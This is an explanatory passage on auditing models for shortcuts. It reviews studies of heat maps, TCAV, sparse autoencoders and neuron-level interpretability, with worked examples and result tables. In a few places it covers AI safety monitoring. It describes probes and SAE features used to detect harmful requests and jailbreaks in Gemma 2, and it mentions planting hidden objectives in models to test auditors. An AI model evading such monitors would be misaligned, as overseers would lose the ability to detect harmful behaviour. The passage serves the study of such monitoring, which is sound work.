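Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag. To test whether explanations would help, they trained networks on three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and telling ten dog breeds apart. The planted artefacts were a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. Each appeared with only one class, which for the hand X-rays was "pre-puberty".

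They measured reliance with a score. If *f*(*x*) is the class that the model chooses for image *x*, and *j* is the class that the artefact accompanied in training, then

score = P( *f*(*x* with artefact) = *j*, given that *f*(*x*) ≠ *j* )

For example, the score is 0.9 if adding the tag to 100 scans that the model had placed in other classes makes it classify 90 of them as "pre-puberty". Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as faulty if it scored above 0.85 for one of the artefacts, and as clean if it scored below 0.1 for all three artefacts and every class.

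They tested three kinds of explanation. For attribution, they used four methods, including SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image. The second kind, concept activation, requires the user to supply example images of a concept. They used TCAV, which trains a linear classifier to separate the network's activations for these images from those for other images. The classifier gives a direction in the activations, and TCAV measures how the score for a class changes along it. The third kind ranks the training images by their estimated influence on the model's error for a given test image.

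Adebayo and colleagues scored the heat maps on an index of visual similarity, where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The table gives the range of scores across the four attribution methods for hand X-rays.

| Measure | Heat maps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | Faulty model on scans with the artefact, and an ideal map that marks only the artefact | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
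| Cause for concern | Faulty and clean model, both on scans without the artefact | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | Faulty and clean model, both on scans with the artefact | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

An auditor who already suspected the tag could confirm that a model used it, since the maps of faulty models were fairly close to the ideal map. The maps of models that used the blur were not close to the ideal map, even on blurred scans. Clean models ignored the tag, but when they received scans with a tag, their maps still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the ideal map for a faulty model, so a highlighted tag was weak evidence that a model used it.

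The cause-for-concern measure represents an auditor who doesn't know about the artefact and looks only at ordinary scans. A high score means the faulty model's maps look like a clean model's. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps would not alert such an auditor, but their figures are mixed. One attribution method scored 0.75 for the tag, but the other three scored between 0.35 and 0.39, so their maps did change when the model was faulty. An auditor would still struggle to use this difference, because there is usually no clean version of the model to compare with, and an unusual map of an untagged scan does not reveal that a tag is the cause.

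TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied those artefacts as concepts, but it detected reliance on the blur less reliably. When they tested only concepts a radiologist would choose, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no statistically significant difference between faulty and clean models. TCAV produced fewer false alarms than the heat maps. The ranking of training images also worked only for an auditor who knew what to look for. If the model was faulty, a tagged test scan brought up more tagged training scans, but the auditor had to choose a tagged scan first. A common quality check on such rankings measures the share of top-ranked images from the test image's class, and that share was even higher for faulty models.

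Finally, 200 people examined models that classified dog breeds and rated how likely they would be to recommend each one for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some of them about possible artefacts. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
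| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad heat map | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty models. Without a warning, the explanations lowered the median rating for faulty models from 4 to 3, but a 3 is the middle of the scale and would not stop anyone from deploying a model. Influential training images lowered the rating of clean models just as much. Of the participants, 52 had no familiarity with machine learning, so professional auditors might do better.

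### A trained classifier in place of the auditor

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that these measures are hard to interpret. When they tested the known-signal measure on artificial heat maps, pure noise scored 0.965 and perfect maps scored 1.000. They also argued that an explanation may contain evidence of a shortcut that people miss. To detect such evidence, they replaced the human auditor with a classifier trained to tell the explanations of faulty models from those of clean ones.

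Cardozo and colleagues trained models to sort small computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. The artefacts were a square in the corner, a stripe, and noise over the whole picture. For each artefact, they trained 100 faulty models that relied on it and 100 clean models that did not. They then trained a classifier to tell faulty models from clean ones, using the explanations of 70 models of each kind. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on the explanations of the remaining 60 models, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

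The idea comes from information theory. If *P* is the distribution of explanations from faulty models and *Q* the distribution from clean ones, the lowest average loss that any classifier can reach, measured in bits, is

loss = 1 − *D*(*P*, *Q*)

Here *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If they are identical, the best possible loss is one bit, the same as for a coin toss. Real classifiers often did not reach the best possible loss, so the researchers used accuracy instead, which also allows direct comparisons between different kinds of explanation.

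On the dSprites image set, heat maps scored 0.72 to 0.83 depending on the artefact, and rankings of training images scored 0.80 to 0.89. On the other set, 3dshapes, heat maps scored 0.99 to 1.00 and rankings 0.68 to 0.87. Concept-based explanations did worst on 3dshapes, scoring 0.57 to 0.72. The 3dshapes heat maps revealed faulty models in at least 98% of cases even when the picture lacked the artefact and belonged to an unrelated class, although people could see nothing suspicious in those maps. Learning a shortcut evidently changed how the network processed other pictures too, so a heat map of an ordinary input can contain more evidence than a person can see in it.

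This result does not show that an auditor could find an unknown shortcut, because the classifier was trained on 70 models with the same fault it had to recognise. An auditor who doesn't know the fault has no such examples. A stricter test would score the classifier on artefacts it wasn't trained on. The method also requires 200 models per artefact, which is practical for networks that sort simple shapes but not for large language models, where researchers instead plant hidden objectives in a few models.

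### Heat maps that follow whatever stands out

The false alarms on clean models suggest that heat maps respond to something other than reliance. Clark and colleagues tested whether they highlight whatever is conspicuous, using 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and a translucent watermark. One group of networks was trained with the watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a shortcut. A second group was trained with it on half of each, so it carried no information, and a third was trained without it. The first group learned the shortcut, as its AUC fell from 0.92 on similar pictures to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

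The researchers then applied five attribution methods to the same test pictures with and without the watermark. They divided the average score inside the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture. This ratio was about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it, however they had trained the network. Across all three groups, whether the test picture had the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio. Whether the watermark had been a shortcut or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%. The networks that had never seen a watermark gave it the highest scores.

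A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no trained model, produced maps much like those of the attribution methods. Clark and colleagues also stored the same pictures with high numbers for dark pixels instead of bright ones, which doesn't change how the pictures look. Three of the five methods then assigned less importance to the watermarked area than to the same area without a watermark, although one of the three showed no clear change for networks trained without watermarks. In another experiment, with 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles, most methods attributed more importance to lightness in brighter pictures, whether or not brightness had been a clue in training.

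Clark and colleagues used LRP with the same settings as the researchers who found the horse tags, and they argue that a bright tag might have stood out on those maps even if the model ignored it. This possibility makes the case weaker evidence for heat maps than it first appears. The discovery does not depend on the maps alone, though, because the original researchers also confirmed it by editing the pictures. The tag's brightness alone also doesn't explain why the map for their deep network centred on the horse and rider. Clark and colleagues tested only one type of network and used the methods' default settings.

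A network can also use a watermark without relying on it as a shortcut. If the watermark covers part of a dog, a good network may need to detect it to subtract it from the fur underneath. A heat map that highlighted the watermark would then correctly show what the network uses, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned a shortcut. Removing the sensitivity to the watermark could make the network less accurate.

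These findings also affect the design of planted-shortcut tests, because a method that highlights anything bright will look better than it is if testers plant a bright tag. Clark and colleagues therefore call for tests in which the important features blend into the picture.

### Brain scans with a known answer

In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) found a way to test heat maps without adding anything to the images. Using about 45,000 brain scans, they changed what the network had to predict so that the information could come from only one part of the brain.

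The volume of a structure such as the hippocampus would not do as a target, because it varies with head size and age, and a network could estimate it from other parts of the scan. The researchers therefore calculated how much of the measurement *y* they could predict from general patterns *c*ₖ in the measurements of other structures, and kept only the remainder:

*r* = *y* − Σₖ *β*ₖ*c*ₖ

The weights *β*ₖ come from a regression. A network that predicts *r* has to use the structure itself. To confirm this, the researchers removed the region from the scans, and the network's ability to predict *r* fell to almost nothing. Any map that highlights a distant region is therefore wrong about the network.

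A map scored a hit if the correct region was among the three it highlighted most. It scored a false alarm if it highlighted a place more than 2 cm from that region more strongly than almost anything in or near it. The table shows results for Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and one of the four versions of LRP the researchers tested.

| What the network predicts | Grad-CAM, hits | SmoothGrad, hits | LRP, false alarms | SmoothGrad, false alarms |
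|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caudate, volume | 84% | 100% | 59% | 0% |
| Pallidum, intensity | 71% | 99% | 45% | 1% |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 68% | 99% | 35% | 5% |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 61% | 99% | 15% | 2% |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 14% | 100% | 86% | 22% |
| Hippocampus, volume | 6% | 99% | 72% | 0% |
| Putamen, intensity | 0% | 99% | 40% | 1% |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0% | 99% | 99% | 4% |

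Grad-CAM and LRP are the most common methods in brain imaging research, so earlier conclusions based on them may need rechecking. Siegel and colleagues show that the choice of method can change the conclusion. They trained a network to estimate people's age from brain scans and compared its heat maps for 142 patients with multiple sclerosis and for similar healthy people. According to LRP and Grad-CAM, the fluid-filled ventricles contributed more to the estimates for patients than to those for healthy people, but according to SmoothGrad they contributed less.

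On ordinary photographs the ranking reversed, with LRP and Grad-CAM doing well and SmoothGrad doing worse. The researchers attribute this to some methods being suited to photographs, which have large objects and sharp edges. The principle behind LRP seems sound, because its most basic rule, which is equivalent to gradient times input, did well on the brain scans. The versions of LRP that failed use rules that other researchers had chosen partly because they outline objects clearly in photographs.

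### What a clean result is worth

An auditor who knows a method's detection rate and false alarm rate can calculate how much a clean result lowers the chance that a model relies on a shortcut. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models rely on one, so the chance before the audit is 20%. A method with a 60% detection rate flags 120 of the 200 and misses 80. If its false alarm rate is 10%, it also flags 80 of the 800 clean models and passes 720. Of the 800 models that pass, 80 rely on a shortcut, so the chance after a clean result is 10%. With a 90% detection rate and the same false alarm rate, the method would miss only 20, and the chance would be 20 in 740, or about 3%.

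In general, with a prior chance *p*, a detection rate *d* and a false alarm rate *f*, the chance that remains after a clean result is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [ *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) ]

A method that flags faulty and clean models equally often leaves the chance of a shortcut unchanged at 20%, even if its heat maps look impressive. The prior chance also matters. If half of all models relied on a shortcut, a clean result from the method with 60% detection would still leave about a 31% chance of one. Running the same method again would help little, because it would probably miss the same faults.

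The detection rate is often very uncertain. Bolaños and colleagues built a procedure that doesn't require knowing the shortcut in advance. It silences short pieces of a recording to find the moments that affect the classifier's output. Six audio models then describe those moments, and a language model identifies recurring descriptions. The procedure clearly named three of the four shortcuts that the classifiers had learned, including laughter in a classifier meant to recognise applause. For the fourth, wind in recordings of birds, it produced only the description "continuous sound".

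If a method catches three out of four planted shortcuts, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from 19% to 99%. With the prior chance and false alarm rate from the example, a clean result could leave a risk anywhere from less than 1% to 18%. If the method caught 30 out of 30, its detection rate for that kind of fault would very probably be above 90%.

False alarms are also difficult to count. The procedure never named the planted sound for any of the five clean models, but for the clean applause model it listed "beep" and "explosion" as well as "applause". Cut-off music can sound like a beep, and applause resembles an explosion, so the researchers, who knew what they had planted, could explain the extra entries. An auditor without that knowledge would have had to investigate both.

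A detection rate, however precise, applies only to the kind of fault tested. SmoothGrad found the right region on at least 99% of Siegel and colleagues' brain scans, but when Adebayo and colleagues used it on blurred hand X-rays, its maps had a similarity of only 0.20 to the ideal map. Results also vary widely within one type of scan. On the hand X-rays, SmoothGrad's similarity score was 0.66 for the tag, and on the brain scans, Grad-CAM's hit rate ranged from 84% to zero depending on which structure the network had to measure.

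Suppose that 100 of the 200 faulty models in the example rely on tags, which a method detects 90% of the time, and the other 100 rely on something like a blur. The method flags 10% of the blur models, no more often than it flags clean models. It then misses 10 of the first group and 90 of the second, so a model that passes has a 12% chance of being faulty. An auditor who had tested the method only on tags would estimate that chance at 3%.

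Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, propose grading interpretation methods on five tiers, each requiring stronger independent evidence than the last. The lower tiers cover criteria such as accuracy, expert review and stable results. The fourth, which concerns transfer to new data and domains, requires tests on at least dozens of varied tasks, a clear statement of where the method applies, and trials in realistic settings where the testers know the right answer. The fifth requires new experiments that confirm what the method suggested.

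Sanchez and Yu graded four methods, all of which Yu had helped develop, and none got more than "partial" on the fourth tier. Two of the methods explain language models. One traces the contributions of internal components, and the other masks parts of the input to find words that act together. Even their strongest example, a method for finding interactions between genes, fell short on transfer, although laboratory experiments had confirmed four of its five suggestions about a heart disease.

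## Breaking a model's activity into readable features

In the planted-shortcut tests, heat maps were least useful for the blurred background, which has no clear outline for a map to mark. An auditor can also look for such a cue inside the model. If a network detects that a picture is blurred, its activations should differ between blurred and sharp pictures, wherever the blur is. But a single activation often seems to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers have tried to separate these responses by training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the activations of both narrow and general models.

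### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes the activations *h* at one point in a network, often a list of several thousand numbers. It turns them into a longer list *z* in which most entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild the original:

*z* = *S*(*Eh* + *a*)

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *b*

The first line is the encoder. *E* holds its weights, *a* is a list of constants, and *S* sets most of the results to zero. In the second line, each column of *D* is one entry in the SAE's dictionary, a direction in the space of activations. Each number in *z* is a feature, and its value is the amount of the corresponding entry in the mixture. Training adjusts the weights to make the squared error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² small across many activations.

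A dictionary with more entries than the activations have numbers can rebuild the same activations in many ways, so the SAE needs a reason to prefer one of them. Some designs add a penalty for activity and minimise

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* Σⱼ |*z*ⱼ|

where *λ* sets the price. Others use a top-k rule, under which *S* keeps only the *k* largest features and zeroes the rest. A common variant fixes the average number of active features over many inputs instead of the number for each one.

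Suppose an X-ray network has only two internal numbers at the chosen point. The first measures how clearly a chest drain is in view, and the second measures fluid around the lung. The dictionary has three entries: (1, 0) for the drain, (0, 1) for the fluid, and (0.6, 0.8). A scan produces the activations (3, 4). The SAE could rebuild them exactly as either 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) or 5 × (0.6, 0.8). The penalty is 7*λ* for the first and 5*λ* for the second, so training favours the second.

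A top-k SAE with *k* = 1 gives the same result. If its encoder weights match the dictionary entries, the drain feature gets 3, the fluid feature gets 4 and the third gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, so the SAE keeps only the third.

A natural label for the third feature is "drain with fluid", although the network registers the drain and the fluid separately and later layers may use only the drain. An auditor who checked the drain feature on this scan would find it inactive. Interpretability researchers call this problem feature composition. Sparsity can also discard information. For a scan with the activations (3, 1), the three features get 3, 1 and 2.6. The SAE keeps only the drain feature and rebuilds (3, 0), which drops the weak sign of fluid.

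### Labels written by a language model

Training produces numbered features without labels. Because there are thousands of them, researchers usually ask a large language model to write the labels. They show it some passages that activate a feature strongly and some that don't activate it at all, and it describes the difference. To check the label, they give a language model only the label and new passages, and ask it which ones activate the feature.

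The usual score is F1, which for this test is

F1 = 2*H* / (2*H* + *A* + *M*)

with *H* hits, *A* false alarms and *M* misses. Suppose 100 of 200 new passages activate a feature, and the language model picks out 95 of them along with 25 others. The label scores 190 / (190 + 25 + 5), or 0.86. Random guessing would score about 0.5, but a label vague enough to fit every passage would have 100 hits and 100 false alarms, and would score 0.67. A middling score can therefore belong to a label that says almost nothing. Even a high score shows only when a feature is active, and leaves open whether the model relies on it.

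### A model that writes X-ray reports

*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to MAIRA-2, a model that takes a chest X-ray and writes the findings section of a radiology report. MAIRA-2 falls between the two kinds of model because its subject is narrow, but it writes free text instead of choosing from a fixed set of outputs. Its seven-billion-parameter language component started out as Vicuna, a general chatbot.

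The researchers trained an SAE on 34.7 million sets of activations from the model's middle layer, each with 4,096 numbers. The SAE had 16,384 features, of which 256 were active at a time on average. GPT-4o wrote labels for 16,299 of them. Of these, only 288 (1.8%) scored above 0.75 in the check, and 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5.

The best labels were specific. One feature responded to descriptions of chest tubes being placed or removed (0.96), another to a twisted or calcified aorta (0.89), and a third to the word "however" where it hinted at a problem (0.93). Many of the worst labels were generic. Seventeen features shared a label about comparing current and earlier images, which describes much of what radiologists write.

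An auditor of the drain detector would hope to find a chest-tube feature. But GPT-4o received only text, because the researchers doubted that it could interpret X-rays reliably. They also gave the SAE only the last of each image's 1,369 sets of activations. The label therefore shows that the feature follows what reports say about tubes. A feature that responded to a hospital's stamp would be much harder to label this way, because radiologists have no reason to mention the stamp.

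Bouzid and colleagues then tried to steer the model on 7,906 X-ray studies. For each of a set of well-labelled features, they added ten times the feature's dictionary entry to the activations at every word. A language model judged whether the intended content of the report had changed from the original, and whether anything else had.

Even the most successful feature, for fluid around the lung, changed only the intended content in just 11.3% of reports. In another 27.4%, it changed the intended content but also altered other findings. When the researchers strengthened a feature labelled as telephoning urgent results to a doctor, one report gained a collapsed lung and a second pocket of fluid but did not mention a telephone call. Across all features, about 35% of attempts changed nothing.

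Some of these failures come from the measurement method, since a fluid feature can't add fluid to a report that already describes it. But the side effects are still too large for an auditor to assume that a labelled feature controls only one concept. Bouzid and colleagues point out that their narrow subject allowed a stricter check of side effects than earlier steering studies of general models had made. A judge can compare the findings in a radiology report one by one, whereas a chatbot's answer may change in many ways that are hard to classify as errors.

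### Satellite data and a random dictionary

Earth embeddings are lists of numbers that summarise a year of satellite images for each ten-metre square of land. Scientists use them to map crops, forests and other things on the ground. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) trained SAEs on two public sets of embeddings, AlphaEarth with 64 numbers per square and Tessera with 128. Their main SAEs had 1,024 dictionary entries, with 16 active on average.

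A language model can't label these features by reading passages, so the researchers compared them with existing maps. They sorted the maps' classes into 20 groups, such as water and cropland. A feature matched a group if it could separate at least one of the group's classes from other land with an AUC of 0.65 or higher, where 0.5 is chance. A typical dimension of the raw AlphaEarth embedding matched 12 of the 20 groups, but 88% of the working features in one SAE matched at most one.

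However, 80% of the features matched no group, and only 8% matched exactly one. The researchers also trained an SAE with a dictionary of fixed, random directions. Of its features, 89% matched at most one group, compared with 88% for the trained dictionary, and more matched at least one (234 against 136). A feature that is inactive on almost every square can hardly match a dozen broad types of land, whatever its direction. Training the dictionary did improve the reconstruction, leaving 2.7% of the variation on AlphaEarth unexplained, against 22% for the random dictionary.

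Accurate reconstruction does not prove that the features are good either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a test on artificial data with known true features, in which three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variation. An auditor who gets a tidy list of features from an SAE should therefore ask how a random dictionary performs on the same test.

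Benson and colleagues also tried two practical uses. The first was to find subtypes within broad classes of land. Of the 2,000 places where one woody-vegetation feature was most active, 80% had a tropical rainforest climate. For another feature, 91% had a subarctic or continental climate. These features might distinguish kinds of forest or just parts of the world. When the researchers divided forest patches into compact regions at random, the regions agreed with the climate and vegetation maps about as well as the features did.

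The second use was to warn when a model trained in one region becomes unreliable in another. Benson and colleagues measured how far new places lay from the training data, using either SAE features or the raw numbers, and checked which distance better predicted the model's errors. For tree canopy height, the SAE distance did better in 77 of 88 tests on AlphaEarth and 75 of 88 on Tessera. For elevation, it did no better in 47 of 88 tests on AlphaEarth and 39 of 88 on Tessera. A random dictionary helped just as much as the trained one for canopy height on AlphaEarth. They judge neither use reliable enough for practice yet.

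### Harmful requests to a general model

SAEs had a similar setback on a general model. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported trying to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2, a nine-billion-parameter language model. Some of the requests included a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get round a model's refusals. They trained detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They expected a detector that used only a few SAE features to generalise better than an ordinary probe, which can use every number in the activations and so has more chances to learn a shortcut.

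The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on new jailbreaks. A detector based on a single SAE feature could not learn the training examples. One with about 20 features learned them and did well on similar requests, but did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap. Ordinary probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations also did worse on the new jailbreaks, so the SAE had apparently discarded something relevant, as in the example of the lost fluid.

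This comparison is fair in most respects, because both methods used the same model and the same requests. Its result agrees with the satellite study, where the best raw numbers separated their own type of land from other land better than the best SAE features did (0.84 against 0.75 on average). In both cases, the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect.

The SAE did help the researchers find a shortcut in their own data. They had taken harmful requests from one collection and harmless ones from another, much as the builders of Covid-19 detectors had taken positive and negative scans from different sources. The SAE features revealed that the collections differed in formatting, for instance in how often a request ended in a bracket. The researchers removed these differences before they compared the methods, so the ordinary probes also benefited.

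Finding the shortcut may not have required an SAE. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods gave similar results in searches for spurious correlations. Smith and colleagues thought they could probably have found the spurious correlation they found by other means with more time. They concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform the field and gave research on them a lower priority.

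Peng, Movva and colleagues reply in *Position* that the negative results mostly concern known concepts, and that SAEs are more useful for discovering unknown ones. An auditor who already suspects that a model relies on drains can collect scans with and without them and train a probe. If the auditor has no specific suspicion, an SAE can propose candidates, but when its detection rate is unknown, a list without shortcuts is only weak evidence that the model uses none.

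### Reading the neurons themselves

Several studies from 2026 challenge the belief behind SAEs, that individual neurons are too muddled to interpret. In most layers of a transformer, neurons add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer. Researchers can examine these outputs before or after the layer mixes them.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with SAE features in Llama 3.1, a language model with eight billion parameters. They looked for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that explained how the model makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". To test a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average value and calculated

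faithfulness = (*m*circuit − *m*none) / (*m*full − *m*none)

Here *m* is the strength of the preference for the right verb, measured with only the circuit working normally, with no component working normally, and in the full model. If these preferences are 5.5, 1 and 6 points, the circuit's faithfulness is (5.5 − 1) / (6 − 1), or 90%. They also removed only the circuit, to check that nothing else in the model could do the same job.

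About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect score on both tests, so circuits made of neurons were as small as circuits made of SAE features. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because researchers had measured the mixture instead of the individual neurons. Switching to individual neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better attribution method, which uses a rule from layer-wise relevance propagation, closed the remaining gap. The comparison used the same model, sentences and scoring for both kinds of circuit, but it covered only simple grammatical patterns.

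In October 2026, Cammarata made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a general language model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how much weight weak activations are given and what counts as one job.

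*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion study, has firmer numbers for another Qwen model. The researchers wrote descriptions of the model's neurons with help from AI agents. A language model given only a neuron's description could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron or was random text. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. The researchers tested one model, and the blogger testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody knows whether the techniques work on the leading laboratories' unpublished designs.

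In November 2026, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap explained in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* why neurons may have looked more muddled than they are. They looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. For example, one neuron in a Llama model responds to both a password-cracking program and one of the Gospels, which seem unrelated. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, because the program is called John the Ripper. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

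Shone and Dunlap's second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tested neurons on practical tasks. It found that neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. They detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The advantage of such classifiers in detecting a known concept therefore isn't limited to comparisons with SAEs. With neurons, however, an auditor doesn't have to train a second network, whose errors would add to the uncertainty.

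### Whether a narrow model is easier to read

The headline figures for MAIRA-2, which has a narrow task, and Qwen3-32B can't be compared directly because they measure different things. In MAIRA-2, 1.8% of features were clearly labelled, according to a strict cut-off on an automatic test. In Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons were judged to have one main job. So the gap between the figures doesn't show that narrow models are harder to read. It seems natural to expect them to be easier, because they have fewer things to represent.

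They also concern different parts of a network. Bouzid and colleagues decomposed the residual stream. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that models compress many features into that stream but not into the neurons. If so, the stream would be harder to read than the neurons in any transformer, narrow or general.

The label checks also differed in difficulty. Tigges and colleagues asked a language model to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text on any subject. In the MAIRA-2 study, the passages that did not activate a feature also came from radiology records. A label such as "comparison with an earlier scan" would make it easy to pick out the right passages among random web pages but is nearly useless among X-ray reports. This alone can lower the score of a model with a narrow subject.

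Cammarata's work on image models offers a better-controlled comparison. Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older network that classifies photographs. Cammarata retrained it with architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep networks learn. The training data and model size stayed the same, but 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. The task was no narrower, so narrowness can't explain the improvement.

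If large general models kept each skill in a self-contained part, developers could also cut out that part to get a narrow model that might be easier to read. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark found in *On the creation of narrow AI* that a skill is often not confined to components that can be removed cleanly. Removing components could still produce better small models than training a small model to imitate the large one, and the researchers investigated extra training that gathers the wanted skill into fewer components. In experiments on an artificial task, they also found that a network sometimes has to train on a broad range of problems to learn a narrow skill, because the skill builds on simpler ones.

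The study measured whether skills can be separated, not whether people can understand them. Still, it gives auditors a reason not to assume that a model with a narrow job is simple inside. Developers adapted MAIRA-2, for example, from a general chatbot, so it may still contain much that has nothing to do with X-rays.

### Whether size makes matters worse

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that large models are inherently hard to explain. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might fill a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model would not need to be so large. A summary can describe the main patterns, but it leaves out the unusual cases, where Hendrycks expects many of the risks to lie. He compares models to the weather,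 which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule, and recommends studying patterns across many neurons instead of individual parts.

The argument about length is weaker than it seems. A small X-ray classifier with seven million weights takes up about 28 megabytes, which won't fit into a paragraph either. An auditor can still show that it relies on chest drains, because that claim concerns one feature and doesn't require summarising the rest. The argument about unusual cases is stronger. An auditor who wants to rule out a fault has to account for rare behaviour, and the fault could lie in an SAE's reconstruction error or in the weak activations that a neuron's description ignores.

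There is little evidence for the optimistic reply that larger models have room to represent abstract concepts more cleanly. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* makes the weaker claim that models tend towards concise representations that are easier to interpret than their complexity suggests, and Goodfire's business depends on interpretability. In the closest test, Cammarata trained versions of the improved image network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. The small versions were already clean, though the concepts became finer with size. For example, a neuron that covered many kinds of car in a small version was replaced by separate neurons for specific cars in a larger one.

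*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), measured how size affects the number of neurons a language model needs. For each of 23 open models, it counted the neurons that must be kept per token to limit the rise in prediction error to 2.9%, the figure from the Goodfire study. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons, and the largest needed 21.5%. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many in total. The other three families of conventional design showed the same pattern.

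| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Comparing models within a family is close to comparing like with like, and the results partly support both sides. Larger models use their neurons more selectively, but accounting for everything they do requires more reading. The group also found that the Goodfire result looks weaker when the count includes a part of the network that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched, because the model then keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. Neither figure measures whether people can understand the remaining neurons, and inneratom-ai plans a separate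 test of Cammarata's 90%.

How much an auditor has to read also depends on the question. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons in an eight-billion-parameter model because they were explaining one choice between two forms of a verb. An equally narrow question about a frontier model might have a similarly short answer, while a full account of a small specialised model could be very long.

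None of these studies varied the breadth of a model's task while keeping everything else the same. MAIRA-2 would allow something close to that, since its language component and Vicuna have the same architecture. Researchers could train SAEs in the same way on the same layer of both models, give them the same radiology text, and score the labels by the same method. If MAIRA-2's features were clearly more readable, that would be evidence that specialisation helps.

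## Testing whether the model uses a feature found inside it

To find out whether the diagnoses depend on a well-labelled drain feature, an auditor has to intervene in the model or its input.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests to explain what each kind of evidence supports. If a probe can predict refusals from one layer's activations, that shows only that the information is present there. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the auditor may conclude that the change has this effect on the prompts tested, but not that this is the only mechanism or that it will hold up against new jailbreaks. It is harder still to know which change would have made the model refuse one particular prompt, and the answer may not apply to any other prompt.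 They argue that researchers often have the weaker kinds of evidence but word their conclusions as if they had the stronger.

### Three ways to intervene

The simplest intervention is to edit the input, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the letters between two X-rays. This tests the whole model at once, so it can show that the output depends on a cue but not which components are responsible.

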